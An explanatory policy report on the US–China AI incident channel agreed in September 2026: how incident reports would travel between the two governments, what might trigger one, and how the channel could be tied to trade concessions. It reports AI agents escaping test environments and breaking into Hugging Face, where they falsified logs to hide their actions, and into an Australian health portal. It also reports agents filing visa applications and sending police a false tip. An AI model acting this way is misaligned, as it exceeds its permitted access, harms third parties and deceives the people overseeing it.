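# Whether AI Crisis Communication Can Be Kept Apart from Trade Concessions in US–China Relations

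## What the US–China AI incident channel is and how it was agreed

The US–China AI incident channel is a planned line of communication that either government could use to alert the other to a serious incident involving artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create it during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. They also agreed to hold a series of talks about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses both for the same technology.

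The channel is for the hours after something has gone wrong, whereas in the SI Dialogue officials meet on agreed dates to compare views. Press reports sometimes treat the two as one arrangement.

### What a crisis channel does

A crisis channel lets each government warn the other that something has happened, ask what the other is doing, or give reassurance that an event was not an attack. Suppose an autonomous AI program escaped from a test in the United States and broke into a Chinese government database. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. With a channel, US officials could tell them first, or Chinese officials could ask and get an answer before deciding how to respond.

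Similar incidents have already happened, though not between the US and Chinese governments. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US broadcaster Voice of America, reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

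Such a channel does not cap computing power, open laboratories to inspectors or require anyone to stop a project. Trump made plain that he wanted it that way. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he ruled out sharing American advances with China, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, has not committed to slowing AI development either, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

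A channel's modest scope makes it easier to agree on than an arms control treaty, but also limits its usefulness. Either government can choose to stay silent, and the one receiving a message cannot use the channel itself to check that the message is true or complete.

Governments can run a crisis channel at three levels. A leaders' line connects presidents or their immediate staff. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have likened the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the popular image of such a line. A military channel connects defence establishments, in this case the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army. A civilian or technical line connects ministries, regulators or specialist offices, whose staff may be better placed to work out what an AI system did. The level determines who hears about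 an incident first, how well they understand it and what they have the authority to do about it.

Specialists who spoke to VOA thought the channel would need to operate at more than one level. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought it would probably require dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. Neither government has announced which level it plans to use.

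### The trade matters around the channel

Tariffs, minerals and chips take up much of the US–China agenda, and the same senior officials handle them alongside AI.

The trade truce dates from October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Each side holds back tariffs or export restrictions it could otherwise impose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists Chinese commitments that include ending retaliation against US semiconductor manufacturers and effectively removing export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The two leaders extended the truce by two months in Washington, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

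Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. In 2025 China restricted their export in response to US tariffs, which cut the supply to the United States and other countries. The truce did not fully settle the matter. In September 2026 the White House said it was still working with Beijing to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News.

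The corresponding American instrument is chip export controls, which require a licence to sell China advanced chips, the tools for making them, or access to them. On 20 November 2026, Bessent described the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the US company Nvidia, as the most advanced that China could buy under licence, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

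The Board of Trade is a joint body for commerce in goods that neither side considers sensitive. Its first task is to choose tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods in each direction. A parallel Board of Investment is to deal with market access and the treatment of each other's companies. The White House says the Board of Trade began operating in the week of the Washington summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry says the board's first meeting took place by video on 13 November, according to Ng. These dates are seven weeks apart, which shows how hard it can be to establish when a new US–China body starts work. The same difficulty arises with the AI arrangements.

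### From Geneva to Shenzhen, 2024–2026

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. Officials held the first intergovernmental talks on AI, which Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on in San Francisco six months before. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Keeping the genie bottled*, called the exchange professional and constructive. It led to no joint statement, no cooperation project and no new rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out, and a report from Sandia National Laboratories, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), also rates the outcomes as modest.
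- November 2024, Lima. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this result and counts no further formal discussion of AI risks before the Beijing summit of 2026.
- October 2025, South Korea. Trump and Xi concluded the trade truce.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the following week in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. They did not yet give it a formal shape.
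- 20–25 September 2026, New York and Washington. Bessent met the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents. The summit followed, and both governments announced the channel at its close.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI.

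The channel went from public proposal to announced agreement in less than a week. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late that night. This haste may partly explain why the published wording gives so little detail.

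### The two texts of September 2026

The two governments issued separate statements. The White House published its fact sheet on the night of Friday 25 September, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passage on AI. On 26 September, China published a list of eight points, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in full.

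| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Talks on AI | They "established" the SI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits; next exchange "by November 2026" | They "agree on the establishment" of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, for the same purpose; next exchange "in November 2026" |
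| Military communication | Faster work on military crisis communications (in the Associated Press's paraphrase) | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" |
| Who operates the AI channel | Not defined | Not defined |
| What triggers a message | Not defined | Not defined |
| What a message must contain | Not defined | Not defined |
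| When the channel starts | Not defined | Not defined |

The two sentences on the channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. This has some value, because governments that publish separate accounts of a summit can easily claim different things, and here both have publicly accepted the same undertaking. The undertaking is small, however. In the American text, the SI Dialogue already exists and the two countries have agreed to set up the channel, while in the Chinese text both are still to be established.

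The choice between "SI" and "AI" probably changes nothing in practice. The White House reported in its fact sheet that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI rather than AI, as Khaleej Times noted. This rules out the narrower sense in which many researchers use "superintelligence", for systems that far surpass human ability. In that sense, an "SI incident" could not yet occur. The Chinese list uses "AI" and mentions no such agreement.

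Much more depends on the four blanks at the foot of the table. The operator could be a president's office, a ministry or a technical institute, and each would receive different information and pass it on at a different speed. Official descriptions of the trigger have already varied. On 20 September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The summit texts refer to "incidents", and in November Bessent said "serious incidents". A rogue program that steals patient records from one hospital might count as serious without threatening national security, so the wording could decide whether anyone sends a message. Berkowitz immediately pointed out that the trigger and content were unspecified, and VietNamNet added that neither government had explained how the channel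 would operate or which agency would use it.

The Chinese list also puts trade and AI in separate points, five and seven, and leaves military communication to a closing paragraph outside the eight points. The layout of a press statement is weak evidence of a policy of separation, particularly since China's Commerce Ministry described the matter differently two days later. In its statement of 28 September, which Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* summarised, the ministry counted the consensus on AI among the outcomes of that month's economic and trade talks and said that He and Bessent would set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultation mechanism. On the same day, the Foreign Ministry's Guo made no such link in the remarks that Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes. Guo presented the dialogue as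 an intergovernmental framework and a step towards global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role.

### Where the channel and the SI Dialogue stand

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November 2026, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the SI Dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to a wire report of the speech in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*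 (2026), paraphrased him as hoping to build the notification channel together with China. Both versions describe a channel that did not yet exist almost seven weeks after the summit.

The Shenzhen meeting nine days later did not visibly change that. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timetable or application, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent also spoke of an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither announcement specified who would operate the channel, what would trigger its use or when it would open.

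No report found up to 24 November 2026 shows that the channel has opened, that either government has named an office to run it, or that officials have exchanged even a test message. Its status in early December is unconfirmed. On this evidence, the two governments have agreed to the channel in principle, but it is not known to be working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, the next obvious occasion for an announcement.

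Whether the SI Dialogue has formally met depends on whether the AI discussion during the September trade consultations counts as a session. China's Commerce Ministry treats it as the first. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described that discussion on 21 September as candid, in-depth and constructive. Yeni Şafak, however, attributes to the US administration a plan for "inaugural talks" in November. The ministry's version looks more reliable because the summit texts published by both governments refer to a "next exchange", which fits with a first session having already taken place.

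VOA had reported that officials were expected to hold the November session during or around the APEC summit, and Bessent had promised that the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. But no report can be found of a separate session with its own delegation and agenda. The two governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as having met the deadline, officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been delayed.

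### Two kinds of separation

The channel so far exists only as one sentence in each government's statement. Its details still have to be negotiated, for now by the same people who bargain over tariffs and minerals. They also face a trade deadline, since the truce lapses on 10 January 2027. The question is whether the two governments can agree on the channel's working rules, and keep it open through later quarrels, without either side asking for a trade or chip concession in return. Specialists disagree about whether they should try. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want export controls kept out of AI talks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China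 AI Safety Dialogue*.

The September agreement leaves crisis communication between the armed forces to a separate memorandum, so the AI incident channel could run entirely through civilian offices. But in the first hours, an AI system breaking into a power grid may look exactly like an attack by the other side's forces, and the military officers assessing it would want whatever the civilian office knows. What would the two governments gain and lose by keeping the AI channel separate from their military channels?

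## How an AI incident report would travel between the two governments

Who handles a message and what it contains will largely determine whether the channel can stay separate from trade disputes or the armed forces. Neither government has published a procedure. Asked in Shenzhen on 19 November what minimum safeguards for AI would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

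Any working version would still have to follow roughly the same steps. A developer notices that its AI system has done something wrong and tells its own government. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on and, if it is, send a message over a line that the other government trusts. The other government confirms receipt, asks questions and acts, and eventually the two sides agree that the matter is closed. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the longest delays would come at the start, before any official in either capital knew there was something to report.

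### The developer notices

AI companies test agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in closed or practice environments. Several times in 2026, an agent reached real systems outside the test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. One model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August, and Anthropic made this public in October. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic detected it.

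The attack on Hugging Face took less time to trace, but OpenAI, which developed the agents, was not the first to notice it. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts that the agents worked for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

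The Australian case comes closest to what a US–China channel would have to handle, because the victim was a foreign government. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government appears to have learned of the breach only in September. As a US ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a hostile act. If Chinese officials had found the same traces in a Chinese health database, they would have spent those three months investigating an unexplained American intrusion.

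These are also only the known cases. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some came to light because the companies chose to report them. Chinese developers do not appear to have published similar accounts, which may mean that their agents have caused fewer incidents or that nobody has disclosed the incidents that occurred.

### The developer tells its own government

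Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. As of early December 2026, neither country has a system well suited to the channel.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
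| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal instruction | Developers, to federal officials | "Immediately" | Announced in October 2026; process still in design |
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Operators of affected networks, to regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | In force since November 2025 |

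The state and Chinese deadlines are those of the rules as adopted, and later amendments may have changed the details.

California's 15-day reporting deadline is too long for a crisis, and the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, along with models that deceive their developers outside a test. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified.

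The federal instruction is broader but less settled. Hoefer reports that in October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design the disclosure process. The Pentagon may therefore shape the American end of the system even if civilians run the line to Beijing.

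No federal statute yet requires AI companies to report incidents. None of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described wider incident reporting as a proposal in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that its Democratic sponsor is rewriting. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give companies 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Although that breach began inside a test, the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft,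 which would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The Chinese rules require much faster reporting, but they put the duty on whoever runs the affected network. A Chinese hospital that lost the use of its computers would have to tell the authorities within hours. A Chinese laboratory whose AI agent had broken into an American hospital would have no such clear duty, since its own network would be working normally. Beijing would therefore learn quickly of harm done to China but might learn slowly of harm done by a Chinese company abroad.

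Companies in both countries also have reasons to say little. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

### Officials apply the notification threshold

Officials who receive a report must decide whether to tell the other government, and they may know little about the system involved. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models and does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

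Specialists have suggested several triggers for a report. Triolo told VOA that a likely one would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Technical staff can often confirm this from logs before the damage has been assessed. The drawback is that this trigger would produce many reports, because read literally it would require Washington to tell Beijing even when an American agent broke into an American company.

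Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Reporting only such harm would keep messages rare, but they would arrive late, because the harm has to happen first and the victim will usually know about it before the sender does.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, sorted incidents by intent, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The receiving government most wants to know which kind it is facing, but the sender may be unable to tell in the first hours. An agent can go wrong by itself or because an outsider has fed it hostile instructions. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security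 Agency published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer explains that the term covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, but not actions that an adversary directed. This definition suits engineers, but it would be a poor threshold for reporting incidents through the channel. Under it, if a criminal hijacked an American model and used it to attack a Chinese bank, Washington would have nothing to report, while Beijing would still see an attack from American servers.

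Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions another possibility, notifying the other side when an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack. The table shows how much the tests differ when applied to cases. Each case assumes that the agent came from one country and the affected system was in the other.

| Incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Could look like an attack |
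|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters closed parts of a government health statistics service but takes no patient records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent files unfinished visa applications on a public government website | Doubtful | No | Unlikely |
| Agent sends the police a false tip | No | Only if someone gets hurt | Unlikely |
| Agent shuts down a hospital network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy an advanced model from its developer | No | Not until someone uses it | No |

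In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu raised the case of the stolen model when he asked what an "incident" would include. The theft falls outside every test in the table, although both governments might badly want to know about it.

The last test fits the channel's purpose best, since the channel exists to prevent misreading. It would have covered an incident like the Medicare breach, which the harm test would have missed. But officials in Washington would have to guess how analysts in Beijing would see an event, and vice versa. To reduce the guesswork, the two governments could agree that unauthorised access to certain kinds of system, such as hospitals, power grids, banks and government databases, always triggers a message, and keep the broader test for everything else.

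With such a list, a duty officer could decide within an hour or so, rather than waiting what could be days for several agencies to agree. On the American side, the Super Intelligence Force, the Treasury and the security agencies would all have a claim to be consulted. In China, the internet regulator or the police would probably refer the question up to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks with Bessent, or across to the foreign ministry. Officials in either capital who fear blame for a premature admission will be tempted to wait for more facts.

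### The message goes out and the other side replies

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are a model for sending messages. These offices exchange notifications under arms control agreements. Al-Sayed describes how the American and Russian centres keep a secure line open around the clock and send short messages in fixed formats. A fixed format saves time and requires both sides to agree in advance on what a message must contain. For an AI incident, that might be the time, the systems affected, whether anyone ordered the action, whether it has stopped, and whom to call.

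Al-Sayed also notes that the model fits AI incidents badly because the government can only pass on what a private company has told it. The nuclear centres report on what governments do with their own weapons, so the sender already has the facts.

Authentication means proving that a message comes from the other government. It normally relies on equipment and codes the two sides exchanged beforehand. It matters more than usual here because the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs. A sender would have to check that its account of events was not based on records the AI system had altered.

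Once the equipment exists, transmitting a report takes minutes, but finding the right person to receive it may take longer. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*. Triolo suggested that technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

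The receiving office would confirm receipt, pass the message to whoever is defending the affected network, and send questions back. It would then have to decide how far to believe the answers. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce suspicion between rivals, with no enforcement or verification. A government that had ordered an attack could send the same reassurance as one that had not. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A message would be more credible if it included details the recipient could check against its own records, such as the addresses the agent used and the minute it stopped.

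Closing the case could take weeks. Under the US guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. A summary of those findings would make a suitable last message. Without it, the other government would not know whether the incident could happen again.

### A hospital network, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent being tested at a US laboratory disrupts the network of a large hospital in Shanghai. The timings in this example are invented and are generous to the laboratory.

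| Hour | Event | What Beijing knows without a channel | What Beijing knows with a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves its test environment and enters the hospital's network | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Admissions and patient records stop working; the hospital alerts the authorities | One hospital is down, cause unknown | The same |
| 4 | Investigators trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States | The intruder could be a criminal, a US agency or an AI system | The same, but officials ask Washington whether it knows anything |
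| 6 | The laboratory notices, stops the agent and calls federal officials | The intrusion has ended, or the intruder is waiting | Washington has received the question and is checking |
| 10 | US officials decide that the incident meets the threshold and send a message | Nothing new; other hospitals start disconnecting their systems as a precaution | An agent in a test did it, nobody ordered it, and it stopped at hour 6 |
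| 24 | China's leaders meet to discuss a response | An unexplained American intrusion into a hospital | An American explanation, which investigators have compared with the hospital's own logs |

The message gives Chinese officials a second explanation before they settle on the first, and information they can use to test it. It also tells them that the agent has stopped, so other hospitals can stay connected. It does not restore the hospital's computers or prove that the American account is true. Washington could pass on the same information through an embassy or in a call from Bessent to He, but the channel would add speed, a known office at each end and a format that both sides had already agreed on.

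The weakest assumption in the table is hour 6. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to establish that its agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic took about two months to find the false police tip. On either timetable, the American warning would arrive long after China's leaders had met, and the first message would have to be the Chinese question at hour 4. To answer it, US officials would need to ask every major laboratory whether any of its agents had touched a particular hospital, and get replies the same day. The federal process that Michael is designing covers reports from the laboratories to the government, so searches prompted by a question from abroad would also need a procedure.

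Asking also has drawbacks, because Chinese officials would have to admit that someone had broken into a major hospital and reveal how far their investigators could trace the intruder. If they suspected a US intelligence agency, they might prefer to say nothing and keep watching.

### What a useful warning gives away

The details that make a warning useful are often the ones a government least wants to share. One is the software flaw that the agent exploited. The hospital needs to know about it to protect itself, but the same software may run in thousands of American hospitals. Until the software's maker releases a patch, telling Beijing about the flaw could give Chinese intelligence a way into all of them.

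A warning can also reveal a model's capabilities. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If a report explained how such a system got through a hospital's defences, a rival would learn how far the laboratory had advanced, and perhaps which abilities to aim for. Washington is already sensitive about this. It accuses Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own systems on the models' answers, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* mentions.

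A prompt warning would also expose US surveillance if American intelligence had noticed the agent because it was already watching the hospital's network. China would face the same problem if its own services spotted a Chinese agent inside an American power company. A government in this position might delay the warning until it could claim to have learned of the incident some other way.

Officials can avoid part of the problem by sending less information. Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. A first message could state only when the action happened, what it targeted, that nobody ordered it and that it has stopped. Officials could send details of the flaw once a fix existed. This would suit the hospital example fairly well, because the agent has already stopped. It would work less well while an agent was still active,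 because the defenders would need the technical details at once. A brief message is also harder to believe, because it gives the recipient less to check.

Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and they have not yet written rules for that. Until they do, each government will have legitimate reasons to send few details, report late or send nothing. The other side will find it hard to tell whether a silence is meant to protect information or is a refusal to talk because of a dispute over tariffs or chips.

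## How a communication channel becomes a bargaining chip

Holding back an AI warning because of a quarrel over tariffs would be a form of issue linkage. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) defines this as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on what another state does on a different one. For example, Beijing might offer to staff its end of the AI incident channel if Washington licensed more chip exports, or Washington might stop sending alerts until China shipped more rare earths.

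### Why governments link issues

Economists and political scientists worked out much of the basic theory of issue linkage around 1980. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases a country was trying to use its strength in one field as leverage in another. They also saw a more benign use, in which two governments with different priorities can each concede on the issue they care less about and so complete agreements they would not sign if they negotiated each issue separately.

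Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, was more interested in how governments come to see two issues as connected. He drew on a distinction between tactical linkage, which attaches an unrelated issue purely for leverage, and substantive linkage, which joins issues because negotiators have come to see them as parts of one problem. Tying the AI channel to soybean purchases would plainly be tactical. Tying it to chip exports is harder to classify, since an official could sincerely believe that China's supply of computing power affects how dangerous its AI agents become. But the shared label "AI" is weak evidence that two issues are parts of one problem. Haas thought that negotiators on the law of the sea had packaged their issues prematurely, because the issues had only the water in common. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes and rejects that judgement.

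Adding an issue can also make agreement harder. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) shows that an added issue can create room for a deal, let the stronger side extract a one-sided gain, or eliminate the room for a deal. Sebenius also warns of complexity and organisational trouble, and *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes the added burden of negotiating two issues at once. Technical staff and duty officers could settle most of the rules for an alert line. Attaching a chip licence would bring in the US Commerce Department, Congress and the chip companies, and a delay over the licence would then delay the line too.

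### Four practices that look alike

People who say that a government is "using" AI safety as a bargaining chip may mean any of four things. The first three examples in the table are invented.

| Practice | Example | Does the channel depend on the other matter? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession for opening | Washington licenses some chips, and Beijing then agrees to open the channel | Yes, until it opens | A government refuses the channel, receives something, and drops its refusal |
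| Suspension | Beijing stops answering AI alerts after new US export controls | Yes, once it is working | A working line goes quiet, and the government that cut it names a grievance or demand |
| Using safety talks to argue about trade | Chinese officials spend a session of the SI Dialogue complaining about chip controls | No, unless they also make the channel conditional | The complaint takes up time, but work on the channel continues |
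| Announcing unrelated deals together | The September summit statements | Not on this evidence | Only a shared date and document |

Only demanding a concession for opening a channel and suspending a channel count as linkage in Stein's sense. Trade complaints at a safety meeting waste the time of people who may have little authority over trade, and they can be an early sign that a government will set a condition. But diplomats routinely raise grievances at whatever meeting is available, and a government can do so without intending to close the channel.

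Joint announcements are the weakest evidence that the AI channel was traded for economic concessions. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) puts the channel in the same headline as tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and its summary mentions a Chinese promise to buy American coal. A summit gives every ministry the same deadline, so unrelated agreements tend to appear on the same day.

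But a real exchange can leave the same trace. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that trades of favours differ in when repayment comes and how explicit the obligation is. A tariff cut in September could repay a favour done in May without either government writing the connection down. Looking for a refusal that changed after a concession is therefore more useful than asking which items appeared on the same page.

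### The price of opening a channel

A small model shows when one side might have to offer a concession to get the other's consent. Suppose Government A values a working channel at *a* units and Government B values it at *b*. If no channel opens, each stays at zero. If the channel opens and A gives B a concession worth *t* in some other field, A ends up with *a* − *t* and B with *b* + *t*. Either country could be A. Only the record of the talks could show which of them wanted the channel more, and the model does not depend on it.

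If A were the United States, *t* could be a decision under the Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centres. Guidance issued on 1 December 2026 requires some operators that already serve Chinese companies to get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will consider requests case by case, so it could make small concessions one at a time. These would be valuable to China because losing all overseas computing could stretch the gap between the Chinese developer Moonshot's major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with the company. If A were China, *t* might be faster shipments of rare earths.

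In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargains of this kind, in which the two sides settle on the terms that maximise the product of their gains. Here the product is (*a* − *t*)(*b* + *t*), or *ab* + (*a* − *b*)*t* − *t*², which rises until *t* = (*a* − *b*)/2 and then falls. A concession of that size evens out the gains, leaving each government with (*a* + *b*)/2.

| Value to A (*a*) | Value to B (*b*) | Concession from A to B (*t*) | Each side's final gain | B's gain if the channel opens with no concession |
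|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what either government thinks the channel is worth. The model assumes that each government acts as a single decision-maker, knows how much the other values the channel, bargains with equal skill and patience, and keeps its promises. It also assumes that concessions are divisible and that whatever A gives up is worth the same to B as to A.

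The size of the concession depends on how much more one government values the channel than the other does, not on how highly they both value it. If both valued it at 60, the concession would still be zero. A government that shows how badly it wants a channel while the other seems indifferent invites a demand for a concession.

The assumption that A loses exactly what B gains from a concession is especially doubtful for chips, because a licence that helps one Chinese laboratory could do an American president a lot of political damage in Congress. If A values the channel at 10 and B values it at 2, the concession falls from 4 units to 1.5 when A loses two units for every unit B receives. It falls to zero when A loses five. At that ratio, A also could not gain from winning the consent of a government that values the channel at −2, because the 2 units B needs would use up A's entire gain of 10.

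### When a refusal is believable

If B values the channel at 2, it receives a concession of 4 under the formula, even though it would gain from opening the channel without one. That result depends on B being able to refuse the channel. If A offers no concession, B gains 2 by accepting the channel and nothing by refusing it, so A can reasonably suspect that B will accept. A government that values the channel at −2 is better off refusing it without a concession, and A has good reason to believe that it will.

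In practice A cannot observe *b*, and B has a motive to understate it. Slantchev (2014) describes how players bluff by exploiting an opponent's uncertainty. In the example, if B values the channel at 2 but convinces A that the figure is −2, the concession rises from 4 to 6 and B's final gain rises from 6 to 8. The bluff can also backfire. If A values the channel at only 1, it will not concede the 2 units that B appears to need, and the two governments lose a channel that would have benefited both.

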